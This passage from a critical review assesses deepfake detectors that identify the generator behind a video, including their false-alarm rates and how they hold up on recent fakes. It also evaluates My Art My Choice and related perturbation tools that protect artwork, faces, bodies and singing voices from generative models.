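| Neural Textures | 93.00% | 5.67% | 1.33% |
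| Real video | 91.00% | – | 9.00% |

The system rarely confuses these five generators. It detected 1,480 of the 1,500 fakes and identified the right generator for all but four of them. Of the 20 fakes it missed (1.3%), 17 came from Neural Textures. But it also labeled 27 of the 300 real videos as fake, a false alarm rate of 9%.

If someone ran the method on 100,000 videos, 1% of them fake, it would flag about 987 of the 1,000 fakes and 8,910 of the 99,000 real videos. Only one flag in ten would be correct. Each false alarm would also attribute a real video to a specific generator, which could make the accusation seem better founded than it is. At the pulse method's false-alarm rate of 2.7%, the same collection would produce about 2,700 false alarms.

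In 2022, Çiftçi and Demir called the 91% "fake detection accuracy", although it is the share of real videos that the system recognised. In a supplement to the conference paper, Demir and Çiftçi separate the two measures and give 94.80% as the accuracy for deciding whether a FaceForensics++ video is real or fake. This is the right figure to compare with the 93% of an earlier detector by Mehra and colleagues, which used only phase-based magnification and did not name generators. Demir and Çiftçi instead compare that 93% with their 97.77% for source detection, which makes the improvement look much larger.

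They also checked FakeAVCeleb for bias, using the collection's own labels for ethnicity and gender. Accuracy was lowest for Asian women, at 84.21%, and highest for American men, at 97.44%. They suspect that generators render some groups less faithfully. The groups are too small to establish a difference, since most of the percentages fit groups of 37 to 39 videos. The two extremes would be 32 correct out of 38 and 38 out of 39, and the best and worst of ten groups this small will differ widely by chance fairly often. There could still be a real bias, and a larger test would be easy to run on a collection of this size.

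### Generators the system has never seen

A source detector can only identify generators from its training set. Çiftçi and Demir write that the real class becomes the "chaotic" one, where the network puts videos that it doesn't recognise or can't classify confidently. If they are right, a fake from a new generator will usually be classified as real, and the 1.3% miss rate applies only to the five generators the detector was trained on.

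Ciftci and colleagues tested the pulse method on 48 real and 48 fake videos from each of four other collections. It tended to classify fakes as real when they came from two of the collections, whose generators it had not been trained on. After they trained it on Celeb-DF fakes, it identified 92.17% of them. The remedy is therefore to collect examples from each new generator and retrain, as developers also do to keep a blind detector up to date. By design, source detection lacks the independence from particular generators that Demir values in human signals. Ciftci and colleagues proposed combining their method with FakeCatcher.

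In the introduction to the 2022 paper, Demir and Çiftçi promise results on fakes "in the wild", but the paper gives none. For the conference version, they ran the system on the internet collection they had used for FakeCatcher, but they report a detection rate only for the real videos. The system recognised 92.64% of these, which is consistent with 63 out of 68. This is good evidence that the false alarm rate does not get worse on varied footage, but not that the system can catch unfamiliar fakes, because a detector that called every video real would have scored 100%. About half of the collection is fake, so they could have reported a rate for fakes too. They say only that large movements by the actor in a deepfake reduce accuracy.

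### How older detectors do on current fakes

The generators in the motion paper's two test sets all alter an existing video, and none is a diffusion model. Current systems can generate a whole scene from a text prompt or a single photograph. Several evaluations from 2025 and 2026 measure how this change affects detectors trained on older fakes. Most report the AUC, which is the probability that a detector gives a random fake a higher fakeness score than a random real video, so guessing gives 50%.

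*Deepfake-Eval-2024* (Chandra, Lee and colleagues, 2025) contains 45 hours of video that people had flagged as suspicious in 2024. Three open detectors that had scored 87% to 96% on their original tests scored 50% to 63% on these videos. Two of them were about 21% less accurate on videos that looked diffusion-generated than on the rest. The best commercial system classified 78% of the videos correctly.

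In *DF26*, Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues (2026) tested nine detectors trained on FaceForensics++ on clips of people speaking, made by seven recent video generators. The best detector reached 69.7%, and several were close to guessing. People who watched the same clips without sound recognised 52.6% of the fakes. *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?* (2026) reports worse results on footage of disasters and other crises. With the false alarm rate fixed at 5%, seven detectors caught an average of 2.8% to 7.5% of the fakes, depending on the generator, so they flagged fakes about as often as real videos.

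Using a human signal does not guarantee better results. *PulseGuard* (2026) reports that DeepFakesON-Phys, another group's pulse-based detector, had an AUC of 57.6% on current talking-face fakes. Its AUC was 99.9% on the Celeb-DF face swaps that its developers had used. The AUC fell partly because the face-finding step failed when people turned their heads.

The motion method is not among the detectors in *Deepfake-Eval-2024*, *DF26* or *SynthForensics*, a 2026 benchmark of fully generated videos of people. The closest evidence concerns other detectors that rely on changes over time. In *SynthForensics*, Leotta, Sambataro and colleagues (2026) found that the AUC of 12 face-based detectors was on average 27 points lower on the benchmark's videos than on FaceForensics++. FTCN, which is designed to learn from changes between frames, had the largest drop, with its AUC falling from 99.7% to 44.8%.

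Retraining on the new videos brought FTCN back to 98.4%, but its score on FaceForensics++ fell to 57.1%. When Leotta and colleagues trained it from scratch on four of the new generators, it did almost as well on four others it had never seen. Movement over time therefore still distinguishes these generators' videos from real ones, at least for a network that has seen recent examples. In *Performance Decay in Deepfake Detection*, Richings, Leblanc and colleagues (2025) found movement less useful, as most of their detector's accuracy came from single frames. Its detection rate fell from 98.7% to 64.2% on a version of the same collection made with techniques about six months newer.

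Heavy compression is another likely problem for a method that depends on movements smaller than a pixel. In the tests by Leotta and colleagues, it cut the average AUC of 15 detectors from 68% to 45%. Demir and Çiftçi do not report how their system performs on compressed video.

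## My Art My Choice: altering images so that generative models cannot use them

Detectors can act only once a fake exists, but My Art My Choice lets an artist act earlier, by altering an image before posting it. A diffusion model then produces a useless picture from the altered image. The alteration is an adversarial perturbation, a small change to an input that makes a model fail.

*My Art My Choice* (Rhodes, Bhagat and colleagues, 2023) presents its image-altering method as a tool for artists to use until regulation catches up. Anthony Rhodes, the first author, worked with Demir at Intel Labs, and Ram Bhagat worked with Çiftçi at Binghamton. The team published a shorter version at a computer vision workshop in June 2024.

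### How the system alters an image

A U-Net makes the protected copy. This kind of network shrinks an image to capture its overall content and then rebuilds it at full size, with shortcuts that carry fine detail across. Given an original image I, it produces I′ = I + δ, where δ is the perturbation. If M(I) is the picture that a diffusion model M makes from I, the goal is to

maximise ‖M(I + δ) − M(I)‖, subject to |δ| < φ + ε.

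In words, the model's output for the protected image should differ as much as possible from its output for the original, while the change to the artwork stays within a limit φ that the artist chooses. The term ε is a small margin.

The U-Net learns by minimising a weighted sum of four losses, or penalties. Three of them use P, a perceptual distance that compares the features a trained vision network extracts from two images.

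- The reconstruction loss is a₁P(I, I′) + a₂‖I − I′‖². It keeps the protected image close to the original, and its second part compares pixels to prevent colour shifts.
- The content loss is based on P(I′, M(I′)), the distance between the protected image and what the diffusion model makes from it. This distance should be large.
- The style loss is based on the difference between the Gram matrices of the same two images. A Gram matrix records which visual features occur together, wherever they appear, so it captures texture and brushwork more than layout. This difference should also be large.
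- The noise loss is P(M(I′), N), where N is random noise. It should be small, so that the output looks like static.

The printed total is L = α_R L_R − α_C L_C − α_S L_S + α_N L_N, where the α's are weights. But the definitions of L_C and L_S already begin with a minus sign, so the signs cancel. Taken literally, the equations would train the U-Net to make the diffusion output resemble the protected image, the opposite of its purpose. The workshop version by Rhodes, Bhagat and colleagues (2024) has the same mistake. The equations were evidently meant to subtract each distance once. The code probably did so, because the 2023 version mentions that some terms lower the total, and none could if both minus signs applied.

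The four losses push the new output away from the protected image. None of them contains M(I), the output from the unprotected image. Using the protected image in its place is reasonable when the model is reproducing its input, since M(I) then looks much like I, but it is less obviously right for other tasks.

### How well it works

Rhodes and colleagues measured the results with several scores. The easiest to interpret is the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares the brightness, contrast and local patterns of two images. Identical images score 1. The protected image should score high against the original, and the two diffusion outputs should score low against each other.

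| Images | Original and protected image | Diffusion outputs from each |
|---|---|---|
| WikiArt | 0.87 | 0.26 |
| Historic Art | 0.88 | 0.32 |
| Art 201 | 0.80 | 0.29 |
| FaceForensics++ | 0.95 | 0.73 |

The two outputs have little structure in common for paintings but remain fairly similar for faces, so protection is weaker in the test most relevant to deepfakes. The U-Net also altered the faces less than the paintings, which may explain part of the difference. The face set had only 100 images, about 30 of them for testing.

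Diffusion models start from random noise, so two runs on the same unprotected painting can also produce different pictures. Rhodes and colleagues give no baseline for how similar two such outputs would be, and do not say whether they used the same noise for both images. They also chose a middle setting for how closely the model follows its source image. The gap between 1 and 0.26 in the table therefore overstates the effect of protection by an unknown amount.

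The paper also reports FID, which compares two whole sets of images and gives lower scores to sets that are more alike. On WikiArt, the protected images score 124 against the originals, while the two sets of outputs score 158 against each other. By this measure, the system changes the artworks nearly as much as it changes the outputs. FID runs high on small test sets, so neither number means much alone, but the comparison is hard to reconcile with the description of the changes as imperceptible.

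Some of the other figures look wrong. PSNR and root-mean-square error are both calculated from the squared differences between pixels, so one largely determines the other. The WikiArt outputs' average PSNR of 14.97 implies an average error of at least 45 on the usual scale of 0 to 255, but the published error is 9.66. To test whether the system generalises, Rhodes and colleagues trained it on one art collection and tested it on another, in all six combinations of three collections. Apart from a single digit, the six experiments have only two distinct sets of results, probably because somebody copied entries by mistake. The workshop version omits this test.

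The artist also has less control over the strength of the protection than the formula suggests. Rhodes and colleagues trained several versions of the U-Net with different loss weights, and the artist picks one, but nothing limits how much a particular image changes. At 90% protection, the result no longer looks like the original, and at 80% only some of the original's features are visible. At 50%, the picture is recognizable but visibly changed. At 10%, according to the workshop version, people cannot see the changes, yet the diffusion output is still very different. The higher settings would be unnecessary if that held generally, but the evidence is a set of example images with no scores for each level.

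Rhodes and colleagues tested two kinds of ordinary processing, again with examples only. Heavy blurring weakened the protection, probably because the perturbation consists mostly of fine detail. Strong compression instead made the diffusion outputs even worse, but it also damages the picture itself, so a bad output doesn't prove that the perturbation survived.

### The assumptions behind the protection

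My Art My Choice assumes that the person copying the art does not know about the protection. This is a large assumption for a tool that artists would download from the internet, and someone who feeds a protected painting into a model and gets static back has good reason to suspect that the image has been altered. In 2023 the team planned to test the system against deliberate attacks, but the 2024 version reports no such tests.

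Rhodes and colleagues also call the diffusion model a black box, meaning that the artist can see its inputs and outputs but not its internal weights. To train the U-Net, the software must work out how a small change to the protected image would affect the diffusion model's output. It normally calculates this from the weights, and although it can estimate it from outputs alone, that takes a great many queries. Rhodes and colleagues don't explain which method they used in either version of the paper. They say that the diffusion model was "frozen", but this means only that training left its weights unchanged.

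The noise loss depends on the U-Net only through the diffusion model's output, so it could have no effect unless training had this information. Rhodes and colleagues report that it did have an effect, so they most likely used the model's public weights. If so, the method is not black-box, and the perturbation may be tuned to that one model. They describe the protection as "not limited to specific tasks, models, or domains", but the only diffusion model they name is a standard one from 2021.

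The tests also cover a narrower range of tasks than the claim does. The protection is supposed to work against people who train or fine-tune a model on an artist's work, but the reported tests use single images as input, either to reproduce them or to fill in a missing patch. A perturbation that disrupts these tasks may not disrupt a model that learns a style from many paintings.

Glaze, a popular protection tool from 2023, was built to counter fine-tuning. *Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models* (2025) explains how it works. Glaze picks a style from artists whose work is in the public domain, neither too close to the user's own nor too far from it. It generates a version of the artwork in that style, then alters the original so that its features move towards those of the new version. A model that trains on the altered images should learn the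 wrong style.

Rhodes and colleagues compare My Art My Choice with Glaze only by eye, because they could not reproduce the setup behind Glaze's scores. They also compare results from different tasks, as the Glaze pictures came from text prompts asking for a named artist's style, while their own came from using the artwork itself as a guide. They list the artist's control over distortion as an advantage over Glaze, but Glaze also lets users limit the visible change.

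The paper's better argument is about the model's output. A model that Glaze has misled still produces a competent picture, and someone who doesn't know the artist's work could pass it off as the artist's. Output from My Art My Choice is "in the style of nobody". This would matter to an artist worried about their reputation, though such an obvious failure also alerts the copier.

### Whether image protection holds up

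In *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI*, Hönig, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested Glaze and two similar tools, Mist and Anti-DreamBooth. They found that simple, widely available techniques were enough to imitate the protected artists, and a user study confirmed this. They concluded that the tools give artists a false sense of security. Glaze's developers responded with a new version, 2.1.

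Later studies mostly support this. *LightShed* (2025) presents a system that recognised 99.98% of images altered by NightShade, another protection tool, without flagging any unaltered ones, and that can remove the alterations. It also worked against Glaze. People had downloaded the two tools almost nine million times in total, according to the University of Cambridge's *AI art protection tools still leave creators at risk, researchers say* (2025).

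In February 2026, Pleimling, Abdullah and colleagues used general-purpose image models to defeat six kinds of protection. The models did better than attacks designed for particular tools, and more capable models tended to do better still. The researchers tried but failed to build protections that would resist the attack.

None of these studies tested My Art My Choice, so there is no direct evidence that it fails. But nothing in its design addresses the weakness they found, and its own blur test suggests that it has the same weakness.

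Protections also transfer badly between models. Zhao, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Purify Once, Edit Freely*, ran 2,100 editing tasks on images protected by six other methods. A perturbation tuned to one model often had little effect on a model with a different design. Processing an image with the second model could remove the perturbation, leaving the image open to any later editing. *IPV-Bench* (2026) reports similar results for models that turn a photo into a video. Random noise of the same size worked on at least as many of these models as any purpose-built protection.

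This is a particular problem for a system built around a 2021 diffusion model. *Copying As Defense* (2026) calls protection "a moving target" because recent image editors have replaced the internal network that earlier diffusion models used. Defenders are adapting, and the protection in *VETO* (2026) remains effective across several variants of a current editor, FLUX.2, although these all belong to one family of models.

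Averages can also hide failures on individual works. Kang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Is My Artwork Protected?*, applied six protection methods, again not including My Art My Choice, to 300 artworks. They set a pass mark at the point where raters judged about half of the imitations to have lost the style or become too distorted to use. When they used the same method and strength for every artwork and limited the average visibility of the changes, 10% to 18% of the artworks missed the pass mark, depending on the measure. Among the quarter of artworks that were hardest to protect, 22% to 49% missed it.

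Kang and colleagues then built a tool that predicts how well each artwork will be protected and uses the prediction to choose the method and strength. It cut the overall failure rate to between 2% and 4%. But no setting protected many artworks against an imitator who first cleaned the images thoroughly. My Art My Choice lets artists choose the strength but doesn't predict how well it will work, so they cannot tell which strength a painting needs.

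Defenders reply that a protection can be useful without being unbreakable, because it makes copying harder. *Raising the Cost of Malicious AI-Powered Image Editing*, an earlier paper that Rhodes and colleagues cite, makes this point in its title. Someone collecting millions of images may not bother to clean them, and a casual copier may give up and use another picture. This is the strongest case for My Art My Choice, which assumes an adversary who doesn't know about the protection.

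However, the extra effort required is shrinking. Pleimling and colleagues needed no special skill or knowledge of the protection, and they point out that the defender has only one chance. Once an image is online, its owner cannot strengthen the copies others have saved, while the tools for cleaning them keep improving. Zhao and colleagues add that ordinary processing can accidentally strip a protection, so even a copier who is unaware of it may get past it.

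Two of the tool's creators had doubts about this general approach before they built it. In *My Face My Choice*, Çiftçi, Yuksek and Demir (2022) called basic adversarial attacks "shorter term solutions" and chose to replace faces outright.

A faint perturbation has little downside for an artist and may stop some copying, but it is a poor reason to post work that the artist would otherwise have kept offline. Artists seem to want such a tool. A 2025 version of *My Art My Choice* reports that 98% of 102 artists were willing to use it, though this doesn't show how well it works.

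### Related tools for faces, bodies and songs

My Face My Choice, the proposal for swapping synthetic faces into social media photos, avoids the main weakness of perturbations, which is that they can be removed. Viewers without permission never receive the real face. In tests on party photos, it cut the average accuracy of seven face recognition systems by 61%. Its weak point is the social network, which in one version of the scheme must keep every original photo because people can consent to being tagged and later change their minds.

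Çiftçi, Tanrıverdi and Demir (2024), in *My Body My Choice*, extended the idea to whole bodies, which can identify someone even when the face is hidden. A person in a photo gets four options:

- The system deletes them and fills the gap with plausible background.
- It adds a perturbation that stops software from detecting them, while human viewers see no difference.
- It replaces their body with a very different one in a similar pose.
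- It replaces only their face.

The perturbation reduced a person detector's accuracy from over 97% to almost zero on four collections. Çiftçi and colleagues seem to have tested it only on the kind of detector they designed it to fool, and left attacks on several detectors at once to future work.

Body replacement had a smaller effect. On surveillance images, a system for re-identifying people ranked the right person first 61.3% of the time before the change and 25.8% after. The right person was still among its top 20 candidates 87.1% of the time, down from 96.8%. This would hinder automatic tagging, but an investigator who looked through 20 pictures would usually still find the person.

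*My Music My Choice* also uses perturbations, but on singing. It alters a recording so that it sounds the same to listeners but makes a voice-cloning model produce distorted noise. Binghamton University's *Deepfake songs are exploding. This tool shuts them down* (2026) identifies Demir as head of Cauth AI and Çiftçi's collaborator on the project, and credits three students, Gerald Pena Vargas, Alicia Unterreiner and David Ponce. Çiftçi led the work, according to ScienceBlog. The team presented it at a workshop of the NeurIPS machine learning conference in 2025.

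The team tested the music tool on 150 tracks using STOI, a measure of how intelligible speech is compared with a clean recording, where 1 is best. The protected vocals scored 0.944 and the clones made from them 0.558. The clones are much harder to understand, but STOI doesn't measure whether they still sound like the singer, which would matter most to a musician. The team had not yet compared the tool with similar ones. Like My Art My Choice, it still needs to be tested against deliberate attempts to remove the protection.
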